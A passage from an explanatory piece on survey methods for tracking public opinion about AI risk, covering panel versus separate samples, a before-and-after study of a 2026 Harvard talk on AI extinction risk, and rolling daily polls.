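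margin of error with the same people = margin with separate samples × √(1 − *r*).

With two separate samples of 1,000 people, the margin of error on a change between surveys is about 4.4 percentage points. If the same 1,000 people answer both times and the correlation between their answers (*r*) is 0.7, the margin is 2.4 points. But some people drop out, and those who stay may be unusually interested in the subject.

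Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked members of a random panel about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, with about 1,300 respondents each time. Asking the same people again after September would show who had changed their views about AI's effect on the country, and in which direction.

### The Harvard event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a small study that surveyed the same people twice. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026 arguing that advanced AI threatens human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

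People chose one of seven ranges to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% if each range counts as its midpoint. This change overstates the effect, because the median is the 45th of 89 ranked answers, and with ranges this wide it can only stay where it is or jump by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

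Because Kestin and Soares matched each person's two answers, they could see who moved.

| Familiarity with the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Producing this table required surveying the same people twice. The table is also some evidence that the discussion had an effect, since answering a question twice shouldn't by itself raise newcomers' scores and leave experts' scores unchanged. But people rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard a surprising argument might decide they had known very little before, which would exaggerate the pattern. The expert result is also based on only two people.

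The audience was very different from the public. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. Even before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That left little room for an increase, and agreement rose to 96%. The share who strongly agreed had more room to rise and went from 73% to 85%.

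Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, 22% of first-survey respondents moved up, not 33%. People who stayed may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour, even though the survey was anonymous.

A comparison group would solve part of the problem. If more people wanted to attend than the room could hold, the organisers could choose the audience by lottery and survey everyone twice. Then

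effect of the event = change among attendees − change among the others.

If the others' average estimate rose by 2 points just from thinking about the question again, the event's effect would be 6.4 − 2 = 4.4 points. A third survey a month later would show how much of that effect lasted. This design would still measure the effect only on people who wanted to attend.

### Daily measurement

Nobody knew in August 2026 that researchers would soon need a poll from the week before 8 September. One solution is a rolling cross-section, in which researchers invite a small new random sample every day, so that they always have answers from before an event. They give every sample the same amount of time to reply, so that each day's answers come from a similar mix of quick and slow responders. Otherwise, the first answers after a frightening news story might come mostly from people who follow AI closely.

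With 100 interviews a day, comparing the week before an event with the week after has a margin of error of about 5 points. Comparing three weeks on each side reduces the margin to 3 points, but allows more time for other news to affect the results. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for slower progress were only four days apart. Comparing four days of interviews with the next four would have a margin of about 7 points, so it would be hard to separate the effects of the two events even with a daily survey of this size.

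Analysts usually smooth daily results by averaging the last seven days, which can make a sudden change look like a gradual trend. If concern jumps by 10 points overnight, the average rises by about 1.4 points a day for a week.

A single poll can't measure change, however quickly it follows the news. On 10 September 2026, YouGov asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect. The timing was excellent, but to measure change YouGov would also have needed to ask the same question in the days before. Asking 100 people a day would cost about $14,600 a year at the $0.40 per response that Jones paid on Prolific, though a random panel would cost far more.
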